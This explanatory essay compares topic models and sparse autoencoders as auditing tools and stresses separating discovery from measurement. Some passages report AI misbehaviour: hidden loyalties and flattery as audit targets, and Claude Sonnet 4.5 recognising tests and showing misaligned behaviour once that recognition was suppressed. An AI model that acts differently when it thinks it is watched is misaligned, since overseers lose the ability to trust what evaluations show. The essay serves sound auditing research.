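# Discovery and Measurement as Separate Jobs for Model Auditing Tools

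## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and what an audit asks of them

A model audit examines an AI model for evidence of how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in general as a systematic check, by a qualified party, on whether an organisation's statements are accurate or whether it meets the standards that apply to it, and applies this idea to whole companies. Alignment auditing is narrower, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as a habit of flattering users or a secret loyalty to one country.

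An auditor may want to know how often a model does something specified in advance, such as refusing harmless medical questions. Measuring this is laborious but straightforward. The auditor collects prompts, decides what counts as a refusal, counts the refusals and attaches a margin of error. An auditor may also want to find out what is odd about the model, but can't write a test for that in advance because nobody knows yet what to look for.

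Some tools for the open question decompose texts, or the numbers inside a model, into components that an algorithm has learned without labels. The auditor then looks through the components for a pattern. Topic models are the older tool of this kind, and sparse autoencoders are the newer one.

### Topic models

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over the words in the vocabulary. The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, assumes that each document is generated by drawing its topic proportions, then producing each word by drawing a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic's distribution. Although people don't write this way, the assumption is useful because it lets us work backwards from the words in real documents to infer the topics and their proportions.

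Suppose a chatbot's replies use only six different words, and the topic model has three topics. One reply draws 20% of its words from topic 1, 50% from topic 2 and 30% from topic 3.

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Expected share in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| flour | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| invoice | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
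| sorry | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| cannot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The last column is a weighted average. For "sorry" this is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.24. In general, if θ(k) is the share of topic k in the document and β(k, w) is the probability of word w in topic k, the probability of seeing w is the sum of θ(k) × β(k, w) over all topics.

In practice the analyst has only the documents, so the algorithm has to find the topics and the proportions together by looking for values that would make the observed words likely. An exact answer would require summing over every possible assignment of topics to words, and the number of assignments grows exponentially, so the software approximates. The analyst chooses the number of topics beforehand, and the basic model ignores word order.

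The output is a set of tables like the one above, without meaningful headings. Someone has to look at topic 3, see "sorry" and "cannot" at the top, and decide to label it "refusals". The algorithm has no part in choosing that label. Perhaps topic 3 is about apologies, and half of the replies that use it go on to help the user.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so most of these numbers do not stand for just one thing. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French".

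A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. The overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs. For example, a single dimension can store two features that are never negative, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the two rarely occur together, we can recover both, because a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. The rule for reading them has to treat the two signs differently, though. Shi and colleagues note that in this two-feature case any purely linear rule leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a rule that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly everything as the features get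 sparser.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small network that takes in a model's activations and is trained to reproduce them from a large set of components, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, reported that the learned directions were on average easier to interpret than individual neurons, as measured by automatic scores.

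Write x for the activations at one token, a vector of d numbers, and z for the n latents. The standard form, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out, has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all of them learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder is the easier half to picture. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the columns whose latents are active, each multiplied by its activation value. Training minimises

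‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The network can also reduce this penalty by making the activations of the latents it does use too small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and trained on the reconstruction error alone.

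An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, so n is smaller than d. In an SAE, n is usually much larger than d, because under superposition the model has more features than dimensions, and each feature should get its own latent. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. About 7% of those latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. In their experiments, the share reached 90% without special measures to prevent it.

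Good reconstruction doesn't reliably indicate that an SAE's latents are useful. An SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reproduce every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would reveal no structure. In practice, reconstruction isn't especially good either. When the OpenAI team replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An auditor who looks only at the latents will miss whatever accounts for the difference.

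An auditor can use an SAE to study either the target model (the model under audit) or text. Studying the target model requires access to its activations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) study text. They pass each document through a separate "reader" model, for which they already have an SAE, and record each latent's highest activation anywhere in the document. The document can come from any model, including one that the auditor can reach only through a chat window.

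### How a latent gets its label

The name "latent 42" is no more informative than "topic 3", and tens of thousands of latents are too many to read through by hand, so a second language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. They showed a language model 40 short passages per latent, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a description. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. Jiang and colleagues instead give the labelling model 10 phrases that activate the latent and 10 that do not, and ask what the first group has in common. The non-activating phrases help rule out descriptions that would fit almost any text.

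A latent's label depends on which passages the labelling model is shown. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the passages with the strongest activations tends to produce crisp labels that miss much of what the latent responds to, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful. About 15% of the 131,000 latents in one of their SAEs never activated in the sample, so there were no passages from which to label them.

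Researchers score a label by how well someone who had only the label could predict the latent. In the older method, simulation, a language model reads the label and guesses the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat the label as a classifier. In their detection test, a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, then picks out the passages on which the latent is active. In a related test, which they call fuzzing, the model sees passages with individual tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

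Including passages on which the latent is inactive helps reveal labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly under the simulation method. If 50 of 1,000 passages containing "stop" contained one of those two phrases, the label would have perfect recall because it catches all 50, but its precision would be only 5% because the other 950 don't activate the latent. An auditor who trusted that label would report that the model focused on stopping when the texts were about refusing to stop.

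Newer systems use an agent for the whole job. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that proposes, tests and refines an explanation, then ranks explanations on seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing. Using more metrics does not solve every problem, however. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also point out that a feature may be easy to describe even if the network does not use it.

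These scores are meant to measure what the political scientists Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call label fidelity in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. A label has fidelity if a reader who goes from it to the texts is not surprised by what is there. They write g for the codebook function, which maps a text to the categories or scores in an analysis. A topic model, an SAE latent with a cut-off, and a page of instructions to human coders each supply such a function. Egami and colleagues insist that there is no single correct g, though some suit a given question better than others. They also warn that it is always tempting to give a narrow g a broad label, because the broad label sounds more important.

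### Discovery, measurement and confirmation

Suppose an auditor wants to know how the new version of a chatbot differs from the old one. The auditor sends the same 2,000 prompts to both and puts the replies to 1,000 of the prompts away unread. (The figures in this example are invented.)

Using a reader model and an SAE, the auditor computes how often each latent is active in the remaining replies of each version, and sorts the latents by the difference. One latent near the top, labelled "asks the user to clarify", is active in 9% of the old version's replies and 17% of the new version's. This step is discovery, which means finding a concept or pattern that the investigator could not have specified beforehand. The concept itself can be familiar, as long as the investigator could not have named it as the answer to the question. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a researcher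 may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

The auditor now has a latent and a label, which may not match. The next step is to write a definition, such as "the reply asks for information without which the model cannot do the task", and have an LLM judge apply it to every reply in the first half. An LLM judge is a language model used to classify whether a text shows a stated property. The judge detects the behaviour in 6% of the old replies and 13% of the new. These figures are lower than the latent's because the latent was also active on rhetorical questions. This step does not use the SAE. It is measurement, which means estimating how often or how strongly an already defined concept occurs.

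The gap of seven percentage points is still suspect, because the auditor picked this latent out of tens of thousands for its large gap in these replies, and part of a gap chosen that way is luck. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents. If all of them were active often enough to test, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 650 differences between two identical chatbots. So the auditor fixes the definition and the judge's instructions, opens the second half of the replies and runs the judge over them once. This step, called confirmation, tests a fixed hypothesis on data that played no part in forming it. The figures are now 6% and 10%, so the gap is real but only four points.

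Published work does not always go through all of these steps. Jiang and colleagues compared replies from Grok-4 with those of nine other frontier models on 1,000 chat prompts. One hypothesis they drew from the SAE was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often. An LLM judge then checked every reply for this property and found a difference of 20 percentage points. This measured the discovery but did not confirm it in the sense used here, because the judge checked the same replies that had suggested the hypothesis. A difference that large on 1,000 prompts is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, but the estimate may well be too high.

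Social scientists who work with text have long separated discovery from measurement. The textbook *Text as Data* (2022) treats them as separate tasks, alongside representation, prediction and causal inference. The separation is less settled in auditing, where it matters because it affects whether a decomposition tool should be judged by the hypotheses it suggests or by how accurately it detects concepts named in advance.

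Peng and colleagues take the first view of SAEs. They accept that SAEs have lost to simpler methods in large tests of detecting known concepts, but argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering new ones. An unreliable latent does limited damage in discovery, they argue, because once it has suggested a concept, the investigator can check the texts for that concept directly and discard the latent.

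Those who hold the opposing view cite the same test results. They argue that a tool's results can be checked only for known concepts, and that if it misses concepts known to be present, there is little reason to trust it on the rest. Some would add, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, that the most important problems involve known concepts anyway. Political scientists had much the same argument over topic models.

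Peng and colleagues' reply is persuasive about false alarms, which a later measurement will catch, but much less persuasive about omissions. If no latent leads the auditor to a behaviour they should have worried about, they have no hypothesis to check, and the omission goes undetected.

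## How political scientists validate topic models

Before topic models, political scientists who wanted to know what a legislature spent its time on had to write a list of categories, train people to apply it, and pay them to read speeches. Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) used a cheaper method in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, fitting a topic model to more than 118,000 US Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004. The model produced the categories and assigned the speeches to them.

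Researchers who write a codebook by hand define "defence" before counting the speeches about it, but with a topic model they get the counts first and then have to work out what was counted. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) lists the judgements this requires, none of which is settled by fitting the model. The researcher has to decide whether a topic is coherent, then what to call it, and only then whether it is a good measure of what the label names.

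### Four kinds of validity

A measure is valid if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Quinn and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence of validity before treating topics as measures of attention, as did other early users of topic models in political science.

Semantic validity means that the words and documents in a topic share a meaning, and that the topic's label describes that meaning. Researchers check this by fitting several models, looking at the top words, and reading the documents most strongly associated with each topic. Reading the documents can reveal content that the top words don't show. For example, a topic headed by "troops", "iraq" and "war" might be labeled foreign policy even though half of its Senate speeches are tributes to dead soldiers from the senator's home state.

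Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing. In *Validating Estimates of Latent Traits from Textual Data Using Human Judgment*, Lowe and Benoit (2013) tested this for a popular scaling model by comparing its results with systematic human judgements of the same texts. Scaling models place texts along a dimension such as left to right. Often, though, no good alternative measure exists, which may be why the researcher wanted an automated one.

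In this literature, predictive validity means that attention to a topic changes in response to events outside the texts. A "terrorism" topic should jump in September 2001, and its validity would be doubtful if it stayed flat. A jump is limited evidence that the topic measures terrorism, however, because a topic made up of condolences would jump in the same month.

Hypothesis validity means that researchers can use the measure to test hypotheses that matter to the field. It is circular to accept a measure because it supports a favoured hypothesis and then cite the measure as evidence for that hypothesis. It is safer to start with a relationship that nobody doubts. In 2010, for example, Justin Grimmer used topics in Senate press releases to show that senators talked more about issues related to the committees they chaired. If the topics had shown the opposite, researchers would have suspected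 a problem with the topics.

Ying and colleagues call such checks bespoke because each depends on knowing something about the setting in advance. They regard bespoke checks as the gold standard but concede that these take a lot of work.

### Why each use needs its own check

Grimmer and Brandon Stewart made this practice a general principle in their 2013 article *Text as Data*, with the slogan "validate, validate, validate". They argued that no statistical model of text accurately describes how people write, so we can't infer from a model's assumptions that its output is accurate. We have to check how well it did the task.

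A method's performance also varies substantially with the length, content, formality and grammar of the texts, as the textbook points out in a passage that Karim reproduces for Amherst College students in *Computational Text Analysis*. So no method is best for every text, and success with press releases is only weak evidence that a method will work on floor speeches.

The validation a topic needs also depends on its purpose. Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale used topics to predict which legislative votes concerned the euro crisis. A badly labelled topic would have mattered little as long as the predictions were good. If they had used the same topic as evidence of what politicians chose to talk about, their whole argument would have depended on the label being accurate.

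Validating a topic model takes a lot of work, and little of that work carries over from one study to the next. Ying and colleagues compare topic models with NOMINATE, a method for estimating legislators' ideology from their votes. Its developers and others validated it extensively before it came into wide use, and thousands of studies have since relied on it. Political scientists typically fit, validate and analyse a topic model within a single article, so each team has to do its own validation.

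### Finding the intruder

Computer scientists had mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted the model to most of the documents, then calculated how much probability it gave to the words in the rest. This needs no human readers, but it tests only prediction. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) asked whether the models that predict best also produce the topics that make most sense to people. They devised two tests and ran them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

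In the word-intrusion test, a participant sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just for being rare. Most people shown "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow" pick "apple", but they can only guess when shown "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder. In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, even though it was one of the topic's own words.

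The topic-intrusion test examines how the model has assigned topics to documents. The participant reads a title and the first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's top topics according to the model, and the fourth is an intruder with a low share. The score takes account of how bad a wrong answer is. If θ(true) is the intruder's share of the document and θ(chosen) is the share of the topic that the participant picked, the participant's score is

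log θ(true) − log θ(chosen)

and the document's score is the average over participants. Suppose the intruder has a share of 1%, and two of eight participants instead pick a topic with a share of 20%. Those two score about −3 each (using natural logarithms), the other six score zero, and the document gets −0.75. On Wikipedia articles, people and model agreed well about "Lindy Hop", a dance, and badly about "Book", an article that touches on history, science and commerce.

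Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Two of them were latent Dirichlet allocation and the correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to occur together. The correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics did worst when people judged them. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave unseen words about 4% more probability on average than latent Dirichlet allocation did. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision on the word test.

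The test itself may explain part of this, because an intruder from a neighbouring topic is harder to spot when a model has learned closely related topics. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason the correlated model scored poorly. The other two models' topic intrusion scores hardly changed with the number of topics. So it would be too strong to conclude that better prediction makes topics less meaningful, but it clearly did not guarantee more meaningful ones, much as a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents in a sparse autoencoder.

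### What published articles report

Topic models became routine in political science over the next decade, but published validation did not keep up. Ying and colleagues collected all 20 articles containing the phrase "topic model" that three leading journals published between January 2018 and January 2021. A topic was the outcome in 13 of them and a predictor in 8.

Nineteen articles printed lists of words for at least some of their topics, and more than half gave no other evidence of what the topics meant. Four reported fit statistics such as held-out likelihood. Five reported a custom check, sometimes for only a small part of the model. One article with 46 topics checked one of them against outside events, and another with 450 topics checked two. Ying and colleagues judged a study of village assemblies in South India to be the most thorough. It compared its topics with theoretical predictions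 and with survey responses from people who had observed the meetings.

These counts understate what researchers did, because many probably read documents closely, which is hard to show in print. Some researchers also used topic models only to explore. Ying and colleagues could not reliably separate these uses from the rest, so they do not claim that all 20 articles should have validated the meaning of their topics.

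Still, a topic's top words are weak evidence of what it covers. In the researchers' own data, one topic had the top words "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". Most people would label it healthcare from that list, which gives no hint of reproductive rights, but after reading 50 of its documents, the researchers labelled it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". The label matters because a finding that women in the Senate talk more about healthcare means something quite different from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

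### The tests on senators' Facebook posts

Ying and colleagues wanted checks that any team could run in an afternoon for less than $50 per test and model. They tried the checks on five topic models fitted to 163,642 posts from US senators' Facebook pages. Three were ordinary models with 10, 50 and 100 topics. The other two were meant to be bad. One had 10 topics and was stopped after one step of fitting, and the other had 500 topics, far too many for such short posts.

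Ying and colleagues began with coherence. Participants often found the two intruder tests from 2009 too hard, which made the scores less useful for telling good models from bad, so the researchers added a version with more context. The participant sees four groups of four words, three drawn from the top twenty words of one topic and the fourth from another topic. In their example, three groups are about judges and courts, including one with "judge", "supreme", "rights" and "legal". The intruder is about military service and includes "veterans" and "overseas". Seeing three groups makes the legal theme fairly clear, which it might not be from four single words.

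Participants first had to complete an online training module. Each test used 500 tasks per model. About one task in ten had a known answer, and participants who missed more than two of those could not continue. When the researchers posted the same 500 tasks again, the results repeated.

The barely fitted model scored lowest on all three tests, and the 500-topic model scored below the 100-topic one. On the new test, participants found the intruder nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

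Ying and colleagues also favour the new test because, unlike the older tests, it ranked the five models in the same order as held-out likelihood. This is an odd argument for a test based on one that became known for disagreeing with held-out likelihood. If likelihood is a poor guide to meaning, agreeing with it proves little. The agreement may also be partly due to the choice of models, since any reasonable test should detect the two that were built to be bad. The tests' success in ranking those two low is better evidence.

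A coherent topic can still have the wrong label, which the 2009 tests could not detect because they did not include labels. To test labels, Ying and colleagues picked ten domestic topics and ten military or international ones from the 100-topic model. The three researchers had each labelled the topics independently after reading the top words and 50 documents per topic, and they kept the topics on which their labels agreed best. Research assistants then wrote a second set of labels from the top words alone. They labelled the "Student Loan/Debt" topic "Economy" and the "Equal Pay for Women" topic "Working Class".

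In the label-intrusion test, a participant reads a post on domestic policy and sees four labels. Three are for the post's top domestic topics, and the participant picks the one that doesn't belong. In the optimal-label test, only one of the four labels is for the post's top topic, and the participant picks the label that fits best. The wrong options can come from other domestic topics, which makes the task hard, or from military and international topics, which makes it easy.

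| Test | Wrong options | Careful labels | Quick labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Military or international | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | All domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label | All military or international | 96.4% | 91.8% |

In the second row, where the wrong option came from a completely different field, the quick labels did as well as the careful ones. "Economy" is a poor label for posts about student loans, but it is easy to tell from "Air Force", so it can pass this test. This is worrying because a researcher who ran only this test would not learn whether the label was precise.

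Even the careful labels scored only about 70% on the hard version of label intrusion, and the topics had been chosen because the researchers agreed about them. Ying and colleagues say that results should be well above guessing, but they decline to set a pass mark, partly because difficult documents lower the score whatever the quality of the labels. In their view, the right test depends on the claim. A researcher can rely on these topics to compare domestic with foreign policy, but should be careful when using them to compare student debt with job training.

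A regression on topic shares assumes that going from 10% to 20% means the same as going from 50% to 60%, and intruder tests don't check that assumption. The tests also can't reveal that the model lacks a topic for some subject, because a missing topic never appears among the options.

### Judging the concept apart from the method

In the textbook *Text as Data*, Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart insist on validating measurements. They add that accurate scores for individual documents are not enough, because the researcher must still show that the scores capture the concept of interest. For discovery, they advise judging the concept rather than the method that produced it.

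Discovery has no single correct answer. A researcher could sort the same speeches by issue, tone or intended audience, and none of these is the true arrangement. Chang and colleagues likewise noted that no collection of documents comes with a gold-standard list of topics. Researchers therefore can't calculate accuracy and have to judge an arrangement by whether it helps someone see something worth studying.

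The other reason is that once somebody has defined a concept, it no longer depends on where it came from. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about SAEs. For example, in their 2018 study of how Chinese officials conceal corruption from their superiors, Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen used topic models to explore, then switched to supervised learning, which trains a classifier on labelled examples, for the inference. Flaws in the topics could have led them to a dull idea or made them miss a better one, but they did not use the topics for their counts.

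This leniency applies only if researchers test their revised theories on new data. The textbook describes research as a loop in which people look at data, revise their theories and look again. It also criticizes how articles usually state the theory before introducing the data, even when the theory came from that data. Egami and colleagues meet the requirement for new data by splitting the sample.

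The opposite worry is that researchers will accept the leniency and forget the condition. A topic model produces themes and document scores together, so a researcher who finds an interesting topic already has a score for it in every document. Using those scores takes no extra work, while starting again with a written definition and trained coders might take weeks. In the survey, 13 of 20 articles used topics as outcomes and over half of the articles showed readers only word lists, which suggests that researchers often use the scores as they are. Researchers also choose how to clean the text, how many topics to fit, which of several runs to keep and what to call the result. Ying and colleagues warn that such choices can drift towards the expected finding without anyone intending it.

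This is a serious objection to common practice, but it doesn't refute the principle. Researchers need to show that a topic is accurate if they keep it as a measure, however exploratory the project was at first, but not if they discard it after getting the idea, as Pan and Chen did.

The principle is less helpful for choosing a tool, because a poor method can find an excellent concept by luck, and omissions are as hard to notice as they are with SAEs. Political scientists could often tolerate this, since missing an interesting theme in Senate speeches meant only that a paper went unwritten. An auditor who misses a dangerous behaviour, however, has failed at the main task.

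### From speeches to model outputs

The case for validating each use applies to audits. If an SAE's labels came from web text, good label scores on that text are only weak evidence that the labels fit chatbot replies, which are a different kind of text. The difference between easy and hard wrong options matters too. An auditor testing the label "refusals" should compare refusals with apologies and safety warnings, which are easily confused with them, rather than with recipes.

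In some ways auditors are better placed than political scientists. A political scientist has to wait for an event to see whether a topic's prevalence changes, while an auditor can create an event, for instance by instructing the chatbot to apologise in half of its replies and checking whether the "apology" latent becomes more active. Auditors can also get new data simply by running more queries. LLM judges can apply a written definition to thousands of replies, so auditors have much less reason to keep a discovered component as the measure. Unlike most topic models, an SAE can be reused across many audits, so it may be worth validating one as thoroughly as political scientists validated NOMINATE, with a shorter check for each new use.

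Other parts of the method transfer badly to model auditing. Grimmer knew which committees each senator chaired, so he could be confident about what the topics should show. Auditors have few expectations that firm about a new model, especially about behaviour that someone may have hidden. The crowd tests also assume that a reader can tell from a text whether a label fits. This assumption works for Facebook posts, which Ying and colleagues admit are a comparatively easy case, but less well for long technical transcripts. It may fail altogether for a latent in the target model's own activations, because the text may look the same whether or not a label such as "withholding information" is right.

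Rare behaviours are even harder to detect, because topic models are good at finding what many documents have in common and the label tests use documents drawn at random. Suppose a chatbot inserts praise for a particular government into one reply in 5,000. A random sample of 500 replies has about a 10% chance of containing an example. The topics could pass every test described here even if none of them covered the behaviour the auditor most needed to find.

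## Deciding which job a tool is doing: the dispute over sparse autoencoders

In 2025 three research teams published tests of whether SAEs outperformed simpler tools on useful tasks. Most of the tests involved detecting a concept the researchers had named beforehand, which is measurement, and the SAEs mostly did worse. Researchers still disagree about how much these results count against using SAEs for discovery.

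### Detecting 113 known concepts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Their main experiments used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text.

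An ordinary probe uses the activations directly. For the SAE version, the researchers converted the activations to latents, kept the 16 or 128 that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Because each latent stands for roughly one concept, they hoped the probe would be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns when the data were scarce or messy.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

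Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose one method per task, then scored that method on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

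The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

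An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also use every token, and the share dropped to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they call their final results "substantially more negative" than those in their own earlier post.

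### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's replies so that they express a chosen concept. The team sampled 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE latents and had a language model write texts containing each one. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in the wrong sense, to catch methods that detected only the word and not the concept.

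An LLM judge rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
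| SAE latent chosen using training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means is about the simplest method that uses activations. It takes the average activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added weights.

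The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. When they took the latent whose label named the concept, the average AUC was 0.695. The average rose to 0.917 when they used the training texts to find the latent that best detected the concept, which closes about nine-tenths of the gap to the top method. So the poor headline result for detection comes largely from choosing latents by their labels. Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

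Even the better figure is unimpressive, since counting words did about as well, though verbal habits of the model that wrote the texts may have inflated the word-count result. Choosing the latent from data did not improve steering.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The third team was Google DeepMind's interpretability group. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected that a probe relying on a few meaningful latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

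An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team announced in 2025 that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues say the harmful-intent results alone would not have been enough to prompt this decision. They also cite negative results from other teams, known defects such as latents that fail to activate when they should, and the difficulty of finding tasks on which SAEs beat good baselines.

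They did not conclude that SAEs were useless, and their own project included a small success. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before running the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too.

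Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes SAEs as powerful for unsupervised discovery but recommends building a dataset once there is a clear target to study. One of its examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

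The team still supplies SAEs to others. That same month it released a new set for the Gemma 3 models, though it repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on such tools had lower priority.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

The best evidence that the early tests underrated SAEs concerns steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with labels from human-tagged data. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma-2-9B and compared each latent's activity with the tags users had given the posts. A latent that was active on posts tagged "baseball" and on few others got the label "baseball". They then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check of the latent's effect on the model's output.

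On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting was still better. The improvement remained when the researchers dropped the check on output, which suggests that better labels accounted for much of it.

This is a fair correction to the claim that SAE latents can't steer, but the comparison is more favorable to SAEs than AxBench's. AxBench sampled its concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good latent and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their method shows that an SAE contains some latents that work well, but gives little evidence of whether it has one for a particular concept that an auditor needs. The method also requires labelled data, which would usually be enough to train a probe.

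Progress is less evident for detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced another design and compared it with a matched ordinary SAE on 113 labelled tasks, using probes with one, two or five latents. The new design did no better, though the test covered only one pair of SAEs on a small model.

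### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues begin their defence of SAEs by separating tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. To detect references to basketball, or to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher has to supply the concept. The tasks where SAEs have done well are of the second kind, in which the researcher has only a question and wants the tool to suggest an answer.

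One of their examples comes from Anthropic researchers who used methods closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The model's first line ended in "grab it" and its second in "rabbit". Components for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the activations. They could have trained a probe for "rabbit" only if they had already thought to look for that word.

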